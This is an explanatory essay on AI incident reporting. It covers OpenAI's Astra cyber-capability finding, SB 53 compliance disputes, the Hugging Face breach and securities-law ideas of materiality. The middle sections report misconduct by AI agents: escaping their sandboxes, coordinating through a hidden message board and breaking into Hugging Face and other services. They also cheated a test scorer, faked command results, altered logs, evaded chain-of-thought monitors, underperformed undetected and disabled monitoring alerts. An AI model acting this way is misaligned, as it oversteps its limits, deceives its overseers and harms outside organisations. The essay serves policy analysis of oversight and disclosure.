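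The most direct evidence came from expert-led trials in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. This closely matches the wording of the threshold, although OpenAI still had to judge that success against these two targets showed an ability to attack "many" critical systems.

The choice of standard can change when a duty to report begins. If a developer had to notify a government once it could not rule out Critical capability, OpenAI's deadline would have run from 6 August. If the duty began only when the company concluded that Astra met the threshold, the government might have heard more than three weeks later. The second standard also gives a developer a reason to delay the tests that would show whether a model meets the threshold.

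The cautious standard has a different weakness. As models improve, they pass more of the existing tests, so a developer may soon be unable to rule out a dangerous capability in any new model. A notice containing only that conclusion would be of little use to the recipient. A more useful notice would list which tests the model passed and failed, and what further work could settle the question.

OpenAI has not committed itself to the cautious standard. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, says the company has treated models as over a threshold in such cases "out of an abundance of caution". That leaves OpenAI free to use the cautious standard for one capability and the stricter one for another.

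### The February complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its own framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. SB 53 lets large developers write their own frameworks but requires them to follow what they have written. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

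The dispute is about one entry in a table in the OpenAI framework. For models with High cyber capability, the safeguards column lists protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risk column describes what could happen if a model had this capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In the system card, OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had intended to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

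Other parts of the framework give some support to each side. In a separate entry on long-range autonomy, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response when a model also has a High capability, which fits its reading. But the framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that it is sufficiently protected against a misaligned model. This suggests that OpenAI should have made that argument in a safeguards report, where the Safety Advisory Group would examine the evidence, rather than treating it as a reason not to write one. The critics' reading seems more natural, though OpenAI's is not absurd.

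Even if OpenAI's reading is right, it still had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and it used a different standard of proof for this than for cybersecurity. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If OpenAI had applied its cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it would have been hard to justify leaving the safeguards out.

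The choice mattered in practice because OpenAI said its monitoring of staff use of the model would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. The company reviewed the activity afterwards and could not stop harm as it happened.

The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release, which is a fair criticism whichever reading is correct. OpenAI published its interpretation in the same document as the test results that made it relevant, so outsiders could not check whether the company had always read the rule this way.

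### The September complaint over Astra

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. It covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and describes risk tiers from one to three. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework instead. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It called the older framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer one explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

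For cyber offence, the missing tier makes little practical difference. Tier 3 is defined in almost the same words as Critical, so a reader who knows that Astra is Critical can infer that it is in tier 3. Similarly, tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons matches the older High threshold.

Loss of control is different because the Preparedness Framework does not include it among the risks it tracks most closely. A model belongs in tier 2 if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection, including by systems that monitor its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage, and could underperform on tests without detection. To assign a tier, OpenAI would have had to say publicly whether "sometimes" amounts to "reliably".

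The framework's wording gives OpenAI some room to defend itself. In it, OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory and defines no tiers for manipulation. The framework also provides for a separate model report to record the results of a risk assessment, while system cards contain only "details". OpenAI may therefore have assigned tiers without publishing them, and outsiders cannot tell. But if it did not assign them, it would have to argue that doing so was inappropriate or impracticable even for cyber offence, where its own tests had already produced an answer.

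The EU's Code of Practice, as METR quotes it, requires signatories to define at least one risk tier that the model has not reached. If Astra is in the top tier for cyber offence, OpenAI appears to need to define a fourth tier.

### What companies have promised to tell governments

Companies' promises to notify a government about a threshold differ in what triggers them and how binding they are. The table compares OpenAI's two frameworks with the promises the Future of Life Institute recorded from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in late 2025. Those two companies have revised their frameworks before, so later versions may differ.

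| Company | What triggers a notice | Recipient | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | A model requires stronger protections than the second level of its safety standard | A relevant US government entity | "We will notify" |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | A model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety | Appropriate government authorities, where sharing would help the safety of frontier AI | "We aim to share" |
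| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework | No notice tied to crossing a threshold | Authorities receive reports of incidents that the law makes reportable | No promise about thresholds |

Anthropic's promise was the strongest of these because it applied as soon as a model needed better protection, even if Anthropic already had that protection. Google DeepMind's applied only if the risk was unmitigated, so the company could avoid notifying a government by concluding that its safeguards were good enough. The government would then not hear about the cases where it might most want to check that conclusion. As the institute quotes them, neither promise set a deadline.

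OpenAI has done more than it commits to in its frameworks. It gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, and in August it committed to testing Astra with "relevant government agencies". An agency may learn more from testing a model than from receiving a letter. But this cooperation is voluntary, and the agency may still not know what the company has concluded about the model.

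### Whether a system card does the work of a report

System cards can disclose unfavorable findings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the Astra card, listed among its main points that Astra was harder to monitor than the previous model. The GPT-5.3-Codex card disclosed failed tests, weaknesses in the methods and the disputed wording of the framework, and critics used such disclosures to make their case. Publishing a card for a released model can also help a large developer meet its duty under SB 53 to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments.

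A card usually comes too late to alert a government, though. The Astra card appeared on 3 September, the day of release and four weeks after OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. The public learned of that conclusion earlier only because OpenAI chose to announce it. OpenAI's promise to publish results applies to "major deployments", so it might never publish a card for a dangerous model that it kept for internal use.

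A public document also has to leave out information that would help attackers. OpenAI kept some details of its cyber safeguards in an internal report for this reason, but a regulator could receive them in confidence. Publishing the card doesn't mean that any particular official has read it or has to respond to it.

Cards also change after publication. Within three weeks of releasing Astra, OpenAI had expanded its description of the limits of its alignment tests and corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test. It recorded these changes in a public log, which is good practice, but an official who had read the first version would have had to check again to find them. A developer that reports to a named agency can send the correction to the people who relied on the original.

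## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach

Between late May and late July 2026, OpenAI staff saw agents misbehave on at least four occasions, and each time someone had to decide what sort of problem it was. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction.) The agents, which were working on training tasks and cybersecurity tests, escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Most public information about OpenAI's decisions comes from a technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both of which OpenAI published on 26 August.

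### Two early warnings in May and June

By 26 May some agents had reached the internet from tasks that were supposed to keep them offline. Agents were also leaving each other notes in an internal service that supplied software packages, using it as a message board. Around this time an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and saw some of the disallowed internet access.

OpenAI did not name the team in its report or explain how the team classified what it saw. Training continued, and almost six weeks later the leaders in charge of security incident response still did not know about the message board. The team may have thought the behaviour was ordinary reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developer did not intend. OpenAI often sees reward hacking and patches most cases.

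A closer look in May could have revealed the more serious problem that agents had acted on another company's platform without permission. OpenAI's later investigation found that on 26 May they had used other people's exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face's website. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. They found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. OpenAI therefore had the central facts two weeks before the break-in. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the test, and they let it continue.

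The setting probably made that advice easier to give. ExploitGym's tasks require a model to hack, so an alert about suspicious network activity can look like a sign that the test is working. But the agents were supposed to attack the systems in the exercise, and they were attacking OpenAI's own. They had gained administrator access to the package service the day before the alert and kept using it until 4 July. The staff were also deciding only whether the run could continue, which does not settle whether anyone else should know about the alert.

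### A security incident in July, and then an attack

Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the package service and it failed. The next day responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They opened a security incident, took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw the agents had used. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

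OpenAI now took the problem seriously, but treated it as a software weakness. It replaced credentials, blocked the flaw and told the manufacturer. Those steps were sensible for that kind of problem, but they did not address why agents on separate tasks had worked together to get out. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the board. By 8 July, the day after the tests restarted, agents had created a new one and were back on the internet.

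JFrog was at least told about the flaw. But a vulnerability notice is about a product, so it is a poor way to tell outsiders that a group of AI agents found the flaw and exploited it together.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to another ExploitGym run, and they began stopping the tests. At first they saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its response, and its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package service. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own models were probably responsible, and made the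 matter public on 21 July.

OpenAI staff identified the cause about a day after comparing evidence with the victim. They had reason to compare it sooner, because OpenAI had dealt with a compromise by its own agents on 5 July and learned on 17 July that an unidentified agent had attacked a supplier. However, the connection between the two events is much easier to see in hindsight.

OpenAI's public description also changed. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". In an update on 28 July, it added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and that it had found nothing else as severe or as large. By 26 August, it was calling the event a "warning shot" about loss of control.

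In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post of the same day, it wrote that they "should have". By writing "should", OpenAI admitted a mistake, whereas "could" would also be true if staff had made a reasonable judgement on what they knew. The blog post also listed weaknesses in escalating early warnings among the causes of the incident. For 27 June, "should" is the better word, because the responders had already found agents moving through OpenAI's own network. The decision in May is harder to judge without knowing how much the team saw.

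### What METR and Redwood Research were allowed to examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings and the terms of the investigation. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. The investigators took no payment.

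They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to help each other cheat on ExploitGym, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had worked out how to produce the test's answers within hours, but wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

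Some agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done. In more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, an agent had faked the result of a command. The examples the investigators saw were all trial runs and easy to notice. Agents also altered some activity logs, but the investigators did not see them change the source of the transcripts. The agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

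The agreement limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that investigators could study the period from 26 June to 13 July, but Greenblatt writes that OpenAI defined it as 7 to 13 July and that virtually all the data came from those days. The investigators therefore produced good independent evidence about what the agents did in one week of July, but almost none about how OpenAI's staff had classified earlier warnings. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, remained an open question.

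### The breach under state law

California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53, Mission Local reports. A spokesperson for the Office later said that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

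For three of the four categories of critical safety incident, this is plainly right, since the breach injured nobody and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. Deception of the developer is a harder case. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* omits this category, describing the law as covering only injury, death and catastrophic harm. It also says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to tests designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym measures hacking.

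A case for reporting would start with the false command results and the attempts to alter logs. OpenAI could answer that the agents were mainly trying to fool a scorer, which is a measuring tool and arguably not one of its controls. It could add that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors rely on. Even if the agents did deceive the developer, their conduct would also have to demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI gave some support to the argument that it did by describing the event as evidence that capable agents can work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed.

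OpenAI had a defensible reason not to file, but it could also have justified filing. Snow's statement does not settle the question, because he made it 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published the evidence about falsified records. The answer made little practical difference for the July breach. If OpenAI discovered a reportable incident on 20 July, its report was due on 4 August, two weeks after it had told the public.

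In *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Bailey (2026) reached the same conclusion as California for all three state laws. New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect, but they use California's categories, so the argument about deception would be the same. Bailey wrote on 27 July, also before the evidence about falsified records was public.

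Earlier versions of the California rules would probably have applied to the breach. The July 2025 text of SB 53 covered loss of control that caused financial loss or property damage, and Hugging Face probably lost money because it had to investigate and repair its systems. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed the breach would also have fallen under SB 1047, his broader bill, which the Governor vetoed in 2024.

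### The breach under EU law

The case for a duty to report is stronger in the EU. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the breach to the AI Office. If OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on 20 July, the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach fell on 25 July.

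The main difficulty in applying Article 55 is that the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. On a narrow reading, an incident caused by a model that was never on the EU market creates no duty under the article, even if the developer sells other models there. On a wider reading, a developer that already provides models with systemic risk must also report incidents caused by its unreleased models, since an escaped agent can harm people in the EU whether or not its model is for sale there. The wider reading fits the law's purpose better, but the narrow one is closer to its definition of the companies it covers.

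OpenAI may not have needed to choose between these readings, because some of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI sold a version of that model commercially. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The agents using it ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data into a public dataset. If every agent had used the unreleased prototype, OpenAI would have had a duty to report only under the wider reading. OpenAI's notice to the AI Office does not show which reading is correct, because a company can notify a regulator out of caution.

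### Whether the May and June findings were reportable

Whether OpenAI had to report each earlier finding must be judged by what it knew at the time. The table gives the most plausible answers. The EU entries assume that the Act's duties extend to unreleased models.

| Finding | California, SB 53 | New York and Illinois, if their laws had applied | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
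| Late May: disallowed internet access and notes between agents | No. No injury and no clear deception of OpenAI | No, for the same reasons | No incident report, because staff knew of no harm or serious breach |
| 27 June: agents moving through OpenAI's network during a hacking test | Probably not, unless staff had evidence of deception | Probably not | Possibly a serious cybersecurity breach, with a report due by 2 July |
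| 5 July: administrator-level compromise of an internal service | Arguable. The agents used a forged credential, but the effect on catastrophic risk was unclear | Arguable, with a report due within 72 hours | Probably a serious cybersecurity breach, with a report due by 10 July |

A report to the AI Office on 10 July would have arrived one day before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, so officials could hardly have acted in time. Preparing the report might have helped more than sending it, because someone at OpenAI would have had to explain how agents had obtained administrator access. The responders from 27 June could have told that person about the message board.

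In California, the most likely route for these findings was the confidential summary of catastrophic risk from internal use, which depends on the same internal classification. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists investigations of serious incidents and critical safety incidents among the possible sources for the company's risk assessments. If staff never classed a finding as an incident, it has to reach the assessment another way, such as through test results, or the state may not learn of it.

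### Whether the agents showed Critical capability

The breach was also evidence of what OpenAI's models could do. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts believed the models had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which covers novel attacks on hardened targets.

The experts had a good case. The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, and found previously unknown flaws to do it. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is very close to the wording of its own threshold.

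There are reasons to doubt that the breach shows the model reached a capability threshold. Hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries, some with far more computing effort than OpenAI's public products allow, and they relied partly on credentials that people had left exposed online. Hugging Face is also only one target. The Preparedness Framework is aimed at severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The breach caused far less harm than that. But a capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, so limited damage is weak evidence that the model is below it.

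In its 28 July update, OpenAI put off this question until it had completed its review of the incident. It then planned to take the matter to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee under the Preparedness Framework. With that order, a long investigation into the causes of a breach could delay a decision about the model's abilities, even when evidence about those abilities is available early. Ten days after the update, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a different model.

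### How the label "misalignment" kept another incident private

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach one day after it identified the cause, but it acknowledged that it had not disclosed another episode, from May, in which its agents filled a dormant German wiki for software developers with posts. The outside researchers who made the case public in early September counted about 17,000 posts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

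OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, similar to others it had already shared, and had handled the Hugging Face breach through its usual process for security incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites Reuters as reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the breach. A spokesperson said the company's legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

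The cases differ, since Hugging Face lost private data and the wiki received unwanted text. But OpenAI chose the label based on the cause, which was misaligned agents in both cases. The effect on outsiders would have been a better guide to whether anyone needed to know. Thousands of posts on a stranger's website are a small harm, but they show that agents were acting outside the company without permission.

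OpenAI argued that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web notes that OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which does set deadlines, but acknowledges that the wiki does not fit neatly into any of the Code's categories. On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company was also introducing a new internal process for staff to report safety issues.

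Other developers had similar incidents. In July, according to KQED, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. In Anthropic's case, from April, a researcher challenged an early version of its Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then also found a way to the wider internet. Mission Local reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, the public learned of several incidents in which systems at Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' production systems. SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. The lack of a disclosure before July was therefore poor evidence that a developer's models had stayed contained.

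### OpenAI's new rules for escalation

In its August report, OpenAI described a misalignment protocol that it was adding to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will list behaviours that staff must escalate and the response required at each level of severity. Examples include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or test runs, and circumvention of another organisation's security. OpenAI will also specify which teams must take part and who can pause activity, isolate systems, arrange notices to affected parties and approve a restart.

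The triggers closely match the missed warnings. Agents were coordinating without permission in late May, and by 27 June responders knew that agents in a test were coordinating without permission and moving through the network. Under the planned protocol, both findings should have gone to people with the authority to stop the runs.

OpenAI now also expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff looked for a reason to stop the run and did not find one. If an alert like that one counted as severe, staff would now need to show that it was false to let the run continue.

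More alerts should reach them, too. OpenAI has extended its automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which did not cover the tests in July. It estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate probably overstates how much warning the system would give in future incidents, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this one.

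The planned protocol deals mainly with containing a problem. The decisions it assigns include notifying affected parties "where appropriate" but not reporting to a regulator, so staff could follow every step without asking whether a government should be told.

### Pressure to change the law, and the official inquiries

The breach changed OpenAI's position on regulation. Its leaders had opposed SB 1047, but after the summer they publicly called for SB 53 to be strengthened, Mission Local reports. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had already argued in July that the case showed a need for better information-sharing requirements. In November, the Governor of California also proposed wider incident reporting. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53 as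 it stood.

State attorneys general acted without waiting for a new law. Fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, according to The Next Web, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. The California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that he had served a subpoena on 30 September. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, mentions new reports of a wider Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

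California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The state alleges violations of its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and asks the court to end a public nuisance. It can pursue both claims without proving that OpenAI failed to report a critical safety incident. A company can therefore be sued over an incident, and over what it told the public about it, even if it correctly decided that SB 53 did not require a report.

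Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. OpenAI also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had made possible. According to Boone, Bonta also cited OpenAI's October report that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This finding is closer to SB 53's deception category than the Hugging Face breach is, because it concerns the developer's own monitoring and did not arise in a test. To qualify, it would still have to involve deception and demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

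The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The court has not tested these figures, and part of the gap may come from different definitions of an incident. If the figures are right, about two-thirds of the incidents were not public when the state sued, and the state learned the total by investigating the company.

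## Securities law: what a reasonable investor would want to know

US securities law has dealt since the 1930s with managers who know more about their company than the people buying its shares. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose certain facts to investors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, can punish it for misleading them. Much of this law depends on whether a fact is material. Judges have worked out what "material" means in cases where the company held most of the evidence and the evidence was incomplete. An AI developer with a worrying test result is in the same position.

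### What a shareholder would consider important

The modern definition comes from a takeover dispute. TSC Industries asked its shareholders to approve a sale to National Industries, which already owned about a third of TSC's voting shares. Northway, a shareholder, complained that the document sent out before the vote was incomplete. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted that the document did not mention that National's president and executive vice president held positions at TSC, and that it left out unfavourable information from an investment bank's letter about the offer.

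In the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that an omitted fact is material only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that reasonable shareholders would give it weight when they vote. A lower court had required companies to disclose any fact that a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important, which Marshall rejected as too low a standard. He also described a material fact as one that a reasonable investor would probably have seen as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. The shareholder does not have to prove that anyone would have voted differently.

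Marshall chose the stricter word partly to protect readers. If managers were liable for omitting anything that might matter, they would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, raised the same concern in January 2026 when he ordered a review of the agency's main disclosure rules, which he said now elicit a "plethora of undisputably immaterial information" (Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*).

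The total mix is useful for judging AI findings because it makes a finding's importance depend on what the recipient already knows. If a developer has published that its model can find flaws in web applications, another successful test of the same skill adds little. The first evidence that the model hides its actions from monitoring software would add much more, even if the behaviour did no damage.

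### Probability and magnitude

A fact about the future is harder to judge because the event may never happen. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Basic v Levinson* (1988), a case about merger talks. Representatives of Combustion Engineering began meeting managers of Basic, a smaller manufacturer, in September 1976. The Court noted that Basic publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger, before announcing one in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued because they had missed the higher merger price.

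The Court held that the materiality of a possible event, such as a merger, depends on balancing the probability that it will occur against its expected magnitude for the company. Basic had asked for a clear rule that merger talks become material only once the companies agree on price and structure. The Court refused because investors may care about a merger well before then. It also rejected the lower court's view that Basic had made the talks material by denying them.

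Suppose a company's shares trade at $20 and it is in merger talks with a buyer who is considering an offer of $45 a share. If the talks have a 10% chance of success, the possible gain of $25 a share is worth $2.50 on average, or 12.5% of the share price. Most investors would want to know about the talks, so the merger is probably material even though it is unlikely. Now suppose the company also has a 90% chance of losing a customer, which would reduce the value of each share by 10 cents. The expected loss is 9 cents a share, less than half a percent of the price, so the likely loss of the customer is probably immaterial.

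The Court did not set a numerical cutoff, and multiplying the two figures simplifies the balancing it described. But the calculation shows why a finding should be judged again when the evidence changes. If the chance of a merger rises from 10% to 50%, the expected gain rises from $2.50 to $12.50, although the proposed deal is the same. Similarly, each sign of trouble that OpenAI's staff saw in their agents made a serious escape more probable, so a decision in May not to escalate should have been revisited in June.

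The Court took the balancing test from a case about an internal test result. In 1963 Texas Gulf Sulphur, a mining company, drilled an exploratory hole in Ontario and found unusually rich ore. One hole could not establish the size of the deposit, but several insiders who knew about it bought shares. In 1968 a federal appeals court held that the result was material and treated the purchases as evidence that the insiders thought it important. In *Basic*, the Court also looked at the company's actions, such as board resolutions and instructions to bankers, for signs of how probable the event was.

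This kind of evidence also exists inside an AI company. If executives pause a model or restrict access to it within a day of a test result, they evidently consider the result important, whatever severity label the staff gave it. A reviewer could compare the label with the executives' response without interpreting the test.

### Why 5% is only a starting point

Accountants have long used a rule of thumb that an error is probably immaterial if it changes a company's earnings by less than 5%. In the late 1990s Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, complained that some companies deliberately recorded errors just below such a limit and then defended them as too small to matter. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* quotes him: "Materiality is not a bright line cutoff of three or five percent."

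In August 1999 the agency's staff responded with guidance called Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99. They accepted 5% as a first step but told companies to also consider the circumstances. A small error may be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations, conceals an unlawful transaction or increases managers' pay. Companies must also consider whether several small errors are material when combined.

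Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $98 million, and it reports $100 million when it actually earned $97 million. The $3 million error is only 3% of reported earnings, but it means the company told investors it had beaten expectations when it had missed them.

AI safety rules contain many numbers that could be misused in the same way. A developer might set a threshold of 50% on a hacking test and stop investigating when the model scores 48%. Staff who followed the bulletin's reasoning would also ask whether the model had succeeded at the most dangerous tasks, whether the result contradicted something the company had published, and whether scoring below the threshold let the company avoid expensive safeguards.

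The SEC (1999) wrote the bulletin for managers and auditors assessing errors in financial statements, and cautioned that it was not definitive guidance for judging materiality elsewhere. Flexible criteria without a fixed limit can catch an important small error, but they also give companies more ways to excuse a large one. Managers often argue that an error well above 5% of earnings is immaterial, and SEC staff generally defer to them.

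### Matrixx and the patients who lost their sense of smell

Matrixx Initiatives sold a nasal spray and gel called Zicam Cold Remedy, which brought in about 70% of its sales. According to the investors who later sued, the company received reports between 1999 and 2004, some from doctors, that the product might have caused some users to lose their sense of smell. A researcher also told a Matrixx executive about earlier studies that linked zinc, Zicam's active ingredient, to loss of smell when used in the nose. PharmTech reports that in September 2003 a study at the University of Colorado School of Medicine identified 11 affected users.

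Matrixx did not tell investors about these reports. In 2003 it said it was "poised for growth" and had "very strong momentum" (Liptak, 2011, *Supreme Court Rules Against Zicam Maker*). It also warned that product liability claims could hurt its business, but did not mention that two users had already sued over lost smell. After the press reported on the problem in early 2004, Matrixx called suggestions that Zicam caused loss of smell "completely unfounded and misleading". It later disclosed, in February 2004, that a panel of physicians and scientists it had convened thought the evidence was insufficient to determine whether zinc gluconate affected smell (Casebriefsco, *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*).

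In 2011, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Matrixx's argument that a handful of complaints could not be material unless they showed a statistically significant link, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that such a rule would "artificially exclude" information that reasonable investors would consider significant (*High Court Rejects "Statistical Significance" Materiality Argument*, 2011). She reasoned that doctors and drug regulators act on other kinds of evidence, so investors may reasonably do so too. A rare side effect may never produce enough cases for a statistically significant result, and running a trial to get one can be unethical.

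The Court did not replace this rule with a duty to disclose every complaint, because users of any popular drug will fall ill for unrelated reasons. A company has to consider the "source, content, and context" of the reports, a phrase vLex's *High Court Again Rejects Bright Line Rule For Pleading Materiality* quotes from the judgment. For Zicam, the context included reports from medical specialists, a plausible biological cause, and a threat to the company's main product. The Court was deciding only whether the investors' case could proceed, so it assumed their allegations were true.

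Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality* draws attention to a press release in which Matrixx suggested that studies had cleared Zicam, although the company had not studied loss of smell. An AI developer could make the same mistake by announcing that it had found "no evidence" of a dangerous ability without explaining that it had not run a test capable of detecting it.

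*Matrixx* is the part of this doctrine that best fits AI testing. A model that disables its monitoring in 2 runs out of 500 may not differ from its predecessor by a statistically significant amount. But if staff can see from the logs how the model did it, and the people who designed the monitoring think it could happen again, the result is important in context. A single unexplained failure with no logs would deserve less weight.

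### Material facts that a company may keep private

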